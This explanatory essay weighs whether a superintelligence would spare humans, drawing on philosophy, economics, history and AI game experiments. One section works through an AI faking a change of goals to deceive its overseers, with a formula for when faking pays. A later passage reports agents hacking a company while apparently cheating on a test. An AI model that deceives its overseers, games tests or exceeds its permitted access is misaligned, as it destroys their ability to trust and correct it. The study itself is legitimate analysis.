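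Gauthier accepts that this morality covers only those who have something to offer, which excludes animals and people with severe disabilities from birth. When the parties are unequal, the stronger may gain most from coercion, and his theory gives it no reason to hold back. Many readers take this as proof that morality must rest on more than mutual advantage. They may be right, but an AI that cared only about its own advantage could agree with them and still behave as Gauthier predicts.

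He does offer one argument that favors the weak. He imagines masters who want to stop paying for guards, so they offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. Once free, the slaves have no reason to keep a bargain they accepted only because of past coercion. A master who wants willing cooperation must therefore offer terms that would be acceptable without the threat. This could help humans if a superintelligence needed work that people do well only by choice. If machines could do that work, the superintelligence would need neither willing humans nor guards to coerce them.

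### Fear of stronger agents

An AI that overpowered everyone on Earth might still not be the strongest agent in existence. It could meet older AIs from other civilizations, or be living in a simulation that someone else controls. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that such agents may already have preferences or agreements that set norms for the cosmos. He calls them the "cosmic host" and argues that a new superintelligence should be a good citizen among them. If those norms protected weaker beings, an AI could have a selfish reason to spare humanity.

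The host might take everything from an AI that had destroyed its creators and leave alone one that had spared them. Even if the AI thought this improbable, it could be a strong reason to spare them. For the AI with one star and linear goals, sparing Earth's light would be worthwhile if the chance of the host acting this way were above one in 2.2 billion.

But the AI would also have to consider hosts with other preferences. One might reward AIs that wasted no energy, or object to AIs that let a reckless species survive. The AI's reason to show mercy depends on how much more likely the host is to reward mercy than to punish it. There is some reason to expect hosts to favor mercy, since agents that can't be sure they are the strongest would benefit from a norm that protects the weak. However, the host could adopt a norm that protected every superintelligence and no human, which is the same difficulty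 as in the previous section.

Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) offers a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on anyone enforcing a norm. He argues that when other agents reason as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, even if it can't cause theirs. He concludes that you should choose as you would want all of you to choose. By extension, an AI that spared humans would have some evidence that stronger agents, reasoning in the same way, would spare it.

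Christiano considers arguments of this kind quite strong when the resources at stake are so small. Soares says that one prominent version has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Neither opinion settles much, because the argument works only on an AI that accepts this way of making decisions and believes that the stronger agents resemble it closely enough.

Christiano also suggests a method that might persuade other AIs to spare people. Humans who survived elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had already won, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might then spare people in case it was. The commenter who gave the example about stars doubts that the survivors would have enough to offer, because civilizations like ours that survived might be rare. Aliens would offer a reward only if they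 wanted these particular humans to live, and they might be just as content with a trillion happy beings somewhere else. Redwood Research is more hopeful, because a tiny fraction of powerful beings could be enough if they used a meaningful share of their resources to save humans.

### Changing goals to earn trust

An AI could also change its own goals while it was still weak enough to need human trust. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paperclips. Its programmers become afraid of it and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was strong. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' wishes. This serves its original goal, because it would make no paperclips if it were switched off.

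Such a change makes sense only if the AI expects it to serve its old goals better, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. Soares argues similarly in *Niceness is unnatural* that it is useful for people to care in a way others can verify, because humans can often spot those who only pretend to care and are less willing to deal with them.

An AI might prefer to fake the change. Suppose humans will accept it if they believe it now cares about them, and a real change would mean giving them a share w of its eventual resources. Changing sincerely leaves 1 − w for its old goals. If a fake would fool humans with probability d, and the AI would lose everything if they caught it, faking is worth d. The sincere change is better when

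d < 1 − w

If humans ask for half of everything, the AI will fake the change in its goals if it has more than a 50% chance of success. If they ask for a thousandth, it will fake the change only if its chance is above 99.9%. Humans could therefore make honesty more attractive by asking for very little, which might still be enough to save them. But slight concern for humans would be harder to detect than strong concern, and no one can yet reliably determine an AI's goals.

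Miller and colleagues stress that an AI that is already by far the strongest agent has no such reason to change. But a change made earlier could last, because an AI that had come to care about people would want to keep caring about them. Their fictional AI even searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that might restore its old goals. An early change of this kind is one of the few ways humans' temporary strength could protect them permanently.

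The same pressures could also produce goals that humans wouldn't welcome. An AI might give itself a desire for revenge to deter attacks, or a horror of giving in to threats. If it later faced many equally strong AIs, competition could push it to replace more of its original goals with ones that helped it win allies. In the story, the AIs adopt a little of one another's concerns, so nearly all of them come to care slightly about both humans and paperclips. That good result depends on the first AI still caring about humans when it meets the others.

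### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

A more hopeful claim is that a superintelligence would realize on its own that destroying humanity was wrong. People have sometimes changed their moral views by reasoning, and a much better reasoner might go further. The usual objection is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Miller and colleagues quote. It holds that an agent could in principle have almost any ultimate aim, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

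Miller and colleagues ask what you could say to a brilliant paperclip maximizer that was about to turn you into paperclips. You could point out a mistake in its calculations, if it had made one. Otherwise, the only argument that would matter to it is that sparing you would lead to more paperclips.

Moral insight could save humanity only if there were moral truths that don't depend on what an agent wants, the AI discovered them, and the discovery changed what it did. The orthogonality thesis is mainly an objection to the last condition. An AI could understand every moral argument humans have made and use them only to predict human behavior. Some philosophers believe no one can sincerely judge an act wrong without some motive to avoid it. If they are right, an AI without that motive would not count as making the judgment, but it could still know everything it needed to build its Dyson sphere.

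The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely training is to produce particular goals. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which nearly any combination could exist in any environment, from a weak version, in which each combination could exist in some environment. Their AI that changes its goals to win trust is a counterexample to the strong version, because whether it changes them depends partly on its intelligence. It doesn't support the view that intelligence brings moral insight, since the AI changes its goals to gain trust it needs, without learning anything about right and wrong.

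Even an AI with real moral insight might not favor the people alive now. Suppose it concluded that it should create as much happiness as possible, whoever felt it. If a digital mind could be as happy as a person while using 100 watts, the sunlight reaching Earth could power over 200,000 such minds for every human alive today. An AI that followed this reasoning strictly would replace us for moral reasons. One that believed people have a right not to be killed would leave us alone, so our survival would depend largely on which moral theory was true.

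An AI that wanted to do right but was unsure what that meant would have good reason to wait before killing everyone, because that is irreversible. Sparing them for another thousand years would reduce what a patient AI could eventually reach by about one part in ten million. But this reason applies only if the AI wants to do right, and according to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence does not guarantee that it would.

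## Evidence from human groups and other species

Greater intelligence could help an agent see when cooperation is in its interest, even if it doesn't make the agent kinder. Economists have tested this idea by measuring people's reasoning ability and then paying them to play games with one another.

### Intelligence and cooperation in the laboratory

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 792 people, mostly students, for a series of experiments. In some of these, they split participants into higher and lower scorers on an intelligence test and had each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

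| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 each | Player 12, partner 50 |
| Player defects | Player 50, partner 12 | 25 each |

After each round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. If the partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, a player earns an average of 192 units by cooperating throughout and 125 by defecting from the start.

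Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The higher scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the lower scorers' stayed at about 40%. Lower scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units immediately but lost them much more later. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates, the two groups did equally well.

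Niceness alone doesn't explain the higher scorers' cooperation, because when the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Their intelligence seems to have given them the ability to pass up a small gain now for a larger one later. A superintelligence should be extremely good at that, but in this game cooperation brought the larger gain. If seizure brought more in the long run, the same ability would favor seizure.

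The results for mixed groups are more relevant to relationships between unequal minds. In the first set of experiments, cooperation in these groups rose among both higher and lower scorers, and their earnings converged. Proto and colleagues took this as a sign that the higher scorers were not exploiting the lower scorers.

In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) studied the effect of mixing people with different intelligence scores. About half of their 214 participants in Heidelberg played in groups separated by score, and the rest played in mixed groups. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall, but lower scorers gained and higher scorers lost. During the first 20 matches, players in the low-scoring groups earned about 5.6 units less than players in mixed groups, and those in the high-scoring groups about 2.5 units more.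 The high-scoring groups' advantage later disappeared because the mixed groups caught up.

Higher scorers were also less forgiving in mixed groups than when they played only with one another. If a partner defected while they were cooperating, they were less likely to return to cooperation. Proto and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Lower scorers make more of these mistakes, and in the paper's model, more mistakes push players toward harsher strategies, including never cooperating.

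All humans would make a lot of mistakes compared with a superintelligence. Average error rates in the experiment were between 2% and 10%. If humans made a mistake in 2% of rounds and a superintelligence never forgave one, cooperation would have about a 13% chance of lasting 100 rounds. The trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on needs thousands of rounds, so it would have to include a way to repair honest mistakes, such as paying damages.

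The players in these experiments didn't know one another's scores, whereas a superintelligence would know it was dealing with humans. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) told some players their own score and their partner's approximate score. Among the 100 people who played the prisoner's dilemma, this information made higher scorers about 12.5 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating. They cooperated less when the gap in scores was larger. Lower scorers earned about 2.3 units less in opening rounds, while higher scorers' earnings did not change significantly.

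Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which both players want to agree, but each prefers a different agreement. If they agree, one player gets 48 and the other 25; otherwise both get nothing. Higher scorers who knew their partner had a lower score pushed harder for the 48. They didn't get it more often, but their partners got it less often. When the smaller payoff was 12 instead of 25, revealing the scores no longer significantly reduced agreement. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that lower scorers became less willing to give way, which discouraged higher scorers from pushing. Refusal was a threat because it left both players with nothing, so a superintelligence that could do without an agreement would have less to fear from it.

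All these differences are tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. In Heidelberg, IQ ranged from about 76 to 127, and all the players could follow the same instructions. The games also gave both players the same choices and payoffs. No player, however clever, could rob their partner or change the rules, so the experiments are better evidence about intelligence than about power.

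### Trade and peace

Trade gives people a reason to avoid violence, but merchants have often been attacked, as Jews were in Europe and ethnic Chinese were in Indonesia. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) uses the history of Hindus and Muslims in South Asian towns to study when trade protects people. Between 1850 and 1950, towns that had been ports in the Middle Ages were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns, even though they were poorer and more ethnically mixed. Between 1950 and 1995, they were still half as prone.

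Jha argues that these ports met two conditions. First, Muslim merchants offered access to the markets that had grown up around the pilgrimage to Mecca, which Hindus could neither copy nor steal. Second, any Muslim could enter the trade, so competition kept prices down and Hindus received a share of the gains. Muslim merchants could also take their business to another port if people attacked them.

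Overland trade, which Hindus could copy from Muslims by dividing a long route into short stages, left no comparable legacy of peace. In medieval towns without a port, where Hindu and Muslim artisans were more likely to compete for patrons, a history of skilled crafts was followed by more violence.

Merchants may have chosen ports where people were already tolerant, which would make trade seem to reduce violence more than it did. To check this, Jha looked at towns that became ports because the coastline sheltered ships from storms, and found similar reductions in violence. This makes it more likely that trade itself reduced violence, though no one can rule out every other difference between towns.

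By Jha's conditions, humans would be badly placed to trade with a superintelligence. It could probably learn to do their work and seize their land and power stations, and they would have nowhere else to go. More encouragingly, he finds that peace outlasted Muslim dominance of overseas trade by two centuries. Merchants had formed guilds, joined organizations with both Hindu and Muslim members, and paid for water projects and even Hindu temples. Salib and Goldstein cite studies of trade and peace in support of AI rights, and Jha's suggests that early trade might leave useful institutions behind. But he expects institutions to last when no individual can easily undo them, and a superintelligence might be able to undo them on its own.

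*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) reports a randomized trial with voters on the stronger side of a conflict. Before the 2015 Israeli election, Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen Israeli voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and rewarded them for trading for up to seven weeks. The traders shifted their votes toward parties that were more supportive of the peace process, although they had no direct financial incentive to vote that way. Trading also reduced their opposition to concessions and changed their awareness of the economic risks of conflict. It seems to have drawn attention to costs that voters had underrated. A superintelligence would probably have worked out those costs already, so owning shares shouldn't be expected to teach it the same lesson.

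Studies of trade between states give mixed results. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) examined military conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight when they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight when they traded more with everyone else. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting any one of them. A superintelligence that could trade with other AIs, or make what it needed, would likewise lose less by fighting humans. Most of this research concerns states that can do each other serious damage, so it is weak evidence about conflict with a party that can't retaliate.

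Economic growth might also make people less likely to see a conflict as zero-sum. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 20,000 Americans and found that those whose families had risen economically were less likely to think that one group gains only at another's expense. International surveys show a similar pattern among people who grew up when their country's economy was growing quickly. These are correlations, but they fit Drexler's hope that abundance would make people more willing to cooperate. They are weaker evidence about an AI that calculates its payoffs correctly, because it could recognize a positive-sum situation and still prefer seizure.

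### Land and labor when one side is stronger

The Creek people of the American Southeast were important trading partners of the British, who bought their deerskins and sold them guns and cloth. In 1773, Creek and Cherokee leaders gave up more than two million acres to clear debts to traders. Deer later became scarce, while cotton made the land far more valuable to settlers. In 1814, after a war that had divided the Creeks, Andrew Jackson made them surrender about 23 million acres, including the land of Creeks who had fought on his side. In the 1830s, the United States forced most of the remaining Creeks to move west.

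Trade with the Creeks had been very valuable, and for decades they were strong enough to do serious harm in a war. Then every term in the peace condition moved against them, as the gain from trade fell, their land became worth more, and seizing it became easier. Trade also left the Creeks in debt, which helped buyers get their land. A superintelligence selling things that humans badly wanted might acquire their property in the same way, without fighting.

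Stronger parties have also taken people's labor. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that free land, free peasants and landowners who live off others' work cannot all exist together. Peasants who can farm free land will work for a landlord only if he pays them as much as they could earn on their own. That leaves him no profit unless the state stops them from leaving. Domar had Russian serfdom in mind, but he knew that the theory did not easily explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death had made workers scarce.

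*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers a possible explanation for both cases. In its model, scarce labor makes each worker's output more valuable, so employers have more to gain from coercion. Scarcity can also give workers better alternatives, such as a job in a nearby town, which makes them harder to coerce. Either effect can be stronger, so scarcity can increase or reduce coercion.

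In a simplified example, an employer compares a free worker's wage with the cost of feeding and guarding a coerced one. Suppose the wage is 10, and a coerced worker who does the same job costs 4 to feed and 3 to guard. Coercion saves the employer 3. If labor becomes scarce and the wage rises to 12, coercion saves 5. But if workers can escape to safety in a town, and guarding each one costs 9 as a result, coercion costs 13 and the employer does better to pay the wage.

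Coercion would be easier for a superintelligence if, as seems probable, it could monitor people at almost no expense, and if they had nowhere to escape to. But it might also be able to pay them with things it could produce almost for free, so coercion would save it very little. The cases economists have studied don't settle which effect would be stronger, because human employers have never been able to pay workers well at almost no expense to themselves.

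### How humans treat animals

No human group has ever been as far ahead of another in capability as humans are ahead of other mammals. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimated the total weight of the world's mammals.

| Mammals | Total mass, in millions of tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and other domesticated mammals | 630 | 58% |
| Humans | 390 | 36% |
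| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 | 4% |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 | 2% |

Humans rarely set out to exterminate wild mammals. Farmers cleared forests because they wanted fields, and hunters wanted meat, fur or oil. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the international body that advises governments on biodiversity, counted at least 680 vertebrate species that people had driven to extinction since 1500. It found that changes in land use had done the most damage to nature on land since 1970. Soares expects an indifferent AI to cause this kind of harm, as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

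Cattle and pigs are in no danger of extinction, because people want what they produce. But farmers decide where the animals live and when they die, and people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. An AI that found humans useful might likewise keep many of them in conditions they would hate.

People also give things up for animals. Governments have designated about 17% of the world's land and 8% of its oceans as protected areas, though protection is weak in many of them. This supports Christiano's point that agents may give up a little for weaker beings they care about. But people mostly protect land that is less valuable for farming, such as mountains and deserts, so the sacrifice is smaller than you would expect from the percentages.

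Whaling is a harder case to interpret, because several things helped to end it. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1860s, which apparently gave people less reason to hunt whales. But steamships and explosive harpoons then let whalers catch faster species, and chemists learned to turn whale oil into margarine. *Emptying the Oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century.

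By the 1960s, whales were so scarce that Britain and the Netherlands gave up Antarctic whaling. The International Whaling Commission did not vote for a moratorium on commercial whaling until 1982. By then, scarcity had already ended much of the industry, and vegetable oils and other substitutes made a ban easier to accept. But the law and public concern for whales protected the survivors and gave some populations time to recover. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have grown from a few hundred in the 1950s to about 25,000.

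The exact contribution of each cause is unknown, but the order of events is discouraging. New technology first replaced one use of whales, then made killing them easier and created another use. Restraint became widespread only when whaling was worth little. A superintelligence might skip the dangerous stage. It might also pass through it much faster than humans did, but people would still have to survive it to benefit from what came after.

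### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Some people point out that unequal agents in nature usually help, avoid, or ignore one another, and rarely try to exterminate one another. They see no reason to expect anything different from a superintelligence, even one with misaligned goals. The examples are real, but peace in each case depends on something that might be missing between humans and a superintelligence.

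| Example | What keeps the peace | Why a superintelligence might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Humans protect bees | Bees pollinate crops, and people have no cheap replacement | It might build a replacement |
| Gelada monkeys tolerate Ethiopian wolves near their young | The wolves may keep other predators away, and find rodents more easily among the monkeys | The two species are much closer in strength |
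| Divers swim away from jellyfish | Avoiding them is easy, and they hold nothing divers want | Humans hold land and energy it could use |
| Rival gangs divide up a city | Each can hurt the other | Humans might be unable to hurt it |
| Humans ignore plankton | Few human projects require destroying them | Its industry could change the whole planet |

Grace's ants seem to belong in the last row too, but humans, unlike ants, could at least talk to the stronger party.

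Counting relationships between species also makes nature look more peaceful than it is. Humans don't compete with most species because the two live in different places and need different things. The important cases are those in which both need the same land or energy, and in those cases wild animals have usually lost. The count also leaves out most of the species that humans wiped out long ago, because those relationships can no longer be observed.

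One objection to the argument is that a superintelligence would be far more capable. The reply is that greater capability would make it easier to exterminate humans, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with them, so the odds of each might stay the same. The odds would stay the same only if the stronger party had nothing to gain from the weaker party's property.

Suppose avoiding a species takes 10 units of effort, while exterminating it takes 100 and frees land worth 20 units to the stronger party. Extermination leaves that party 80 units worse off and avoidance only 10, so it prefers avoidance. Now suppose it becomes a hundred times more capable, and the effort needed for each option falls by a factor of a hundred. Avoidance takes 0.1 units, while extermination takes 1 and still frees land worth 20, for a gain of 19, so the stronger party now prefers extermination. If the land were worthless,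 avoidance would still be the better option.

The argument also includes domestication as a peaceful outcome, on the grounds that some pet cats live better than their wild ancestors did. But a pet cat's comfort depends on its owner being fond of it. By weight, most domesticated mammals are farm animals, and few people would choose to live as one.

The argument is strongest against the claim that a superintelligence would have to be hostile. Humans have done most of their damage to other species while pursuing other goals, and they have sometimes stopped when they found a substitute or began to care. Animals could do nothing to make humans care about them, but the people who build a superintelligence may be able to influence what it wants before it becomes stronger than they are.

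## Evidence from experiments with AI systems

Developers can already influence how their AI systems behave toward others. Researchers have tested that behavior by having AI systems play cooperation games, haggle over prices and try to change people's minds. The results give some evidence about whether more capable systems cooperate more and how stronger systems treat weaker ones.

### Larger networks in two simple games

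In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained small neural networks to play two video games by trial and error. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. This earns no points, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture is worth more if both wolves are nearby.

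Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival takes much more skill than collecting apples. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks could learn these harder behaviors, so the effect of greater capability depended on the structure of the game.

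Gathering also offers some support for Drexler's argument about growth. Agents learned to attack when apples were scarce and were more peaceful when apples grew back quickly. When there were enough apples, even very patient agents did not learn to attack, because one player could not collect apples as fast as they appeared. But a superintelligence could build more machines to collect whatever it wanted, so abundance might not have the same effect on it.

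Two other results are less encouraging. Agents attacked more when a hit removed their rival for longer, and agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative in both games. In Gathering, future rewards probably matter because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the shooter can collect apples undisturbed. These networks were tiny, usually with two layers of 32 units, so the results show what is possible but can't be used to predict what a superintelligence would do.

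### Reasoning and free-riding

Experiments with language models have often used the public goods game. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which each of four players either contributes a stake to a shared pool or keeps it. The pool doubles, and all four share it equally. The table shows what each player gains or loses, as a multiple of the stake.

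| Players who contribute | Each contributor | Each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | – |
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A player who keeps their stake instead of contributing it ends up half a stake better off, whatever the other three do. But all four do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does.

Li and Shirado compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played a single round 100 times.

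| Developer and models | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

Prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps also reduced its cooperation rate, from 96% to 33%. Li and Shirado call this pattern "calculated greed", after an earlier finding that people who decided quickly in such games were more likely to cooperate.

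In a single round, a player always earns more by keeping the stake, so o1 may simply have been maximizing its payoff. Repeated play is a better test because contributing now may encourage others to contribute later. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups contributed only about 20% of the time and earned an average of 740.

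This differs from the human experiments, in which people with higher intelligence scores cooperated more in repeated games. The difference may be because those people knew the chance of another round. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so the models could not calculate how much lasting cooperation would be worth.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. Groups with two copies of each model began with a contribution rate of about 58% and ended below 50%. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall, so free-riding reduced the gains available to exploit. GPT-4o could limit its losses by withholding contributions, but humans might have nothing to withhold from a superintelligence.

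*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in groups of seven agents playing 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a pool, which grew by 60% before the agents shared it. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

| Agents | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round |
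|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

If everyone contributed everything, each agent would earn 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. They relied mainly on punishment to keep others contributing, while the language models more often used rewards.

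The reasoning models generally contributed less than the others, but o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, even as its earnings fell. The agents probably lost tokens by punishing one another, since punishments became more common relative to rewards as effort increased. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high-effort version only once, so this is weak evidence against the idea that more reasoning always makes a model less cooperative.

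### Whether the effect survives in newer models

Studies from 2026 suggest that how often a model cooperates depends more on its developer than on how much it reasons. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The study covered many more models than the 2025 experiments but did not directly repeat them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions of the game.

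The trend in cooperation over time depended on the developer. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason did.

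The models were much more alike in games of coordination and strategic depth, so it is unlikely that the uncooperative models simply understood games better. The result fits the orthogonality thesis, at least loosely, because models with similar strategic skill behaved very differently toward their partners.

Behavior in the last round of a game is especially relevant to superintelligence because nobody can retaliate afterward, just as nobody could ever retaliate against an AI that had overpowered everyone. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. It may have valued cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso can't rule out that it failed to reason backward from the end of the game, in which case a more capable successor might defect.

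A model's cooperation in nine rounds does not reliably predict what it will do in the tenth. People would be relying on the same inference if they trusted an AI because it had behaved well while they could still punish it. Cooperative models also did not ask for less when bargaining, so willingness to cooperate in one kind of game is little evidence of generosity in another.

Current reasoning models also respond strongly to how their partners behave. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They cooperated 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42% with those who had a bad one.

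Some reasoning models cooperate readily, especially with partners who cooperate in return, so reasoning doesn't always make models selfish. This is encouraging for humans who can return favors or refuse to deal, but we can't infer from it how a model would treat a partner who could do neither.

### Negotiations between unequal agents

A stronger agent can take a larger share in a negotiation without breaking any rules. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. Zhu and colleagues call the game zero-sum, which is accurate for the price once a deal is certain, but reaching a deal can still benefit both sides.

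One experiment used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three weaker models as its opponents. Weak sellers received 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a copy of itself. GPT-3.5 did worst, receiving 14.1% less. Weak buyers paid up to about 2% more.

These percentages understate the effect because they are percentages of the full price. If a product costs the seller 80% of the usual price, a 9.5% fall in price removes almost half the profit. The loss to buyers was also large compared with what they could hope to gain by haggling. DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 6.1% from another copy of itself, while GPT-3.5 got only 3%.

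Among six versions of the Qwen2.5 model, larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Weaker agents also sometimes harmed their own users. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyer agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price.

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had versions of its Claude model buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic honored the deals from one market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and ran three other markets for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

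For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Replacing a weak seller and a strong buyer with a strong seller and a weak buyer would therefore raise the price by about $5, a quarter of the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

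The people who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

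Anthropic was testing its own models on its own employees, and the stakes were small. Opus may also have found better opportunities, which would make it look better at haggling than it was. But the result agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues and suggests that people could lose ground to stronger agents without feeling cheated. In both experiments, the weaker side still got to trade, and the rules gave the stronger agent no way to take the goods without paying.

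### Persuasion

A stronger party can also get what it wants by changing what the weaker party believes. Unlike truthful persuasion, deceiving people into giving something up is seizure by fraud.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on average, while AI raised it by 12.9. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later coaching, which included practice against the AI, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

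The AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give money. After talking to one or the other, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that factual detail mattered more than model size. A more intelligent AI might therefore not be much more persuasive per sentence,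 but it would have no reason to write as slowly as a person.

People found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones, and hearing more inaccurate claims made them barely more likely to think their partner had lied. A person's consent to a deal with a persuasive AI would therefore be weak evidence that the deal was fair.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that needed lasting political support would therefore have to keep talking to people. But it would need to persuade someone only once to give away money or sign over land, and the effect would fade too late to help them.

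### Harm to outsiders

Soares expects a superintelligence to harm people mainly as a side effect of other projects. Games and negotiations can't easily test this, because they give each agent a partner whose choices affect its score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, suggests that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

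### Limits of the experiments

Developers train language models to behave in ways that people like, so a model's cooperation may only reflect that training. Affonso attributes the differences between developers' models to their training methods. The influence of training is good news for anyone hoping to shape how AI behaves, but it makes the results a poor guide to how an AI would act if it pursued its own goals over many years. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also warn against treating their models' choices as evidence of independent intentions. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these games, and Li and Shirado withheld the number of rounds partly for that reason.

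The stakes were points, pence or second-hand goods, and nobody knows whether a model that shares points would also share something as important as a power station. The amount at stake can matter even within a game, since o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more resources in preliminary trials by Li and Shirado.

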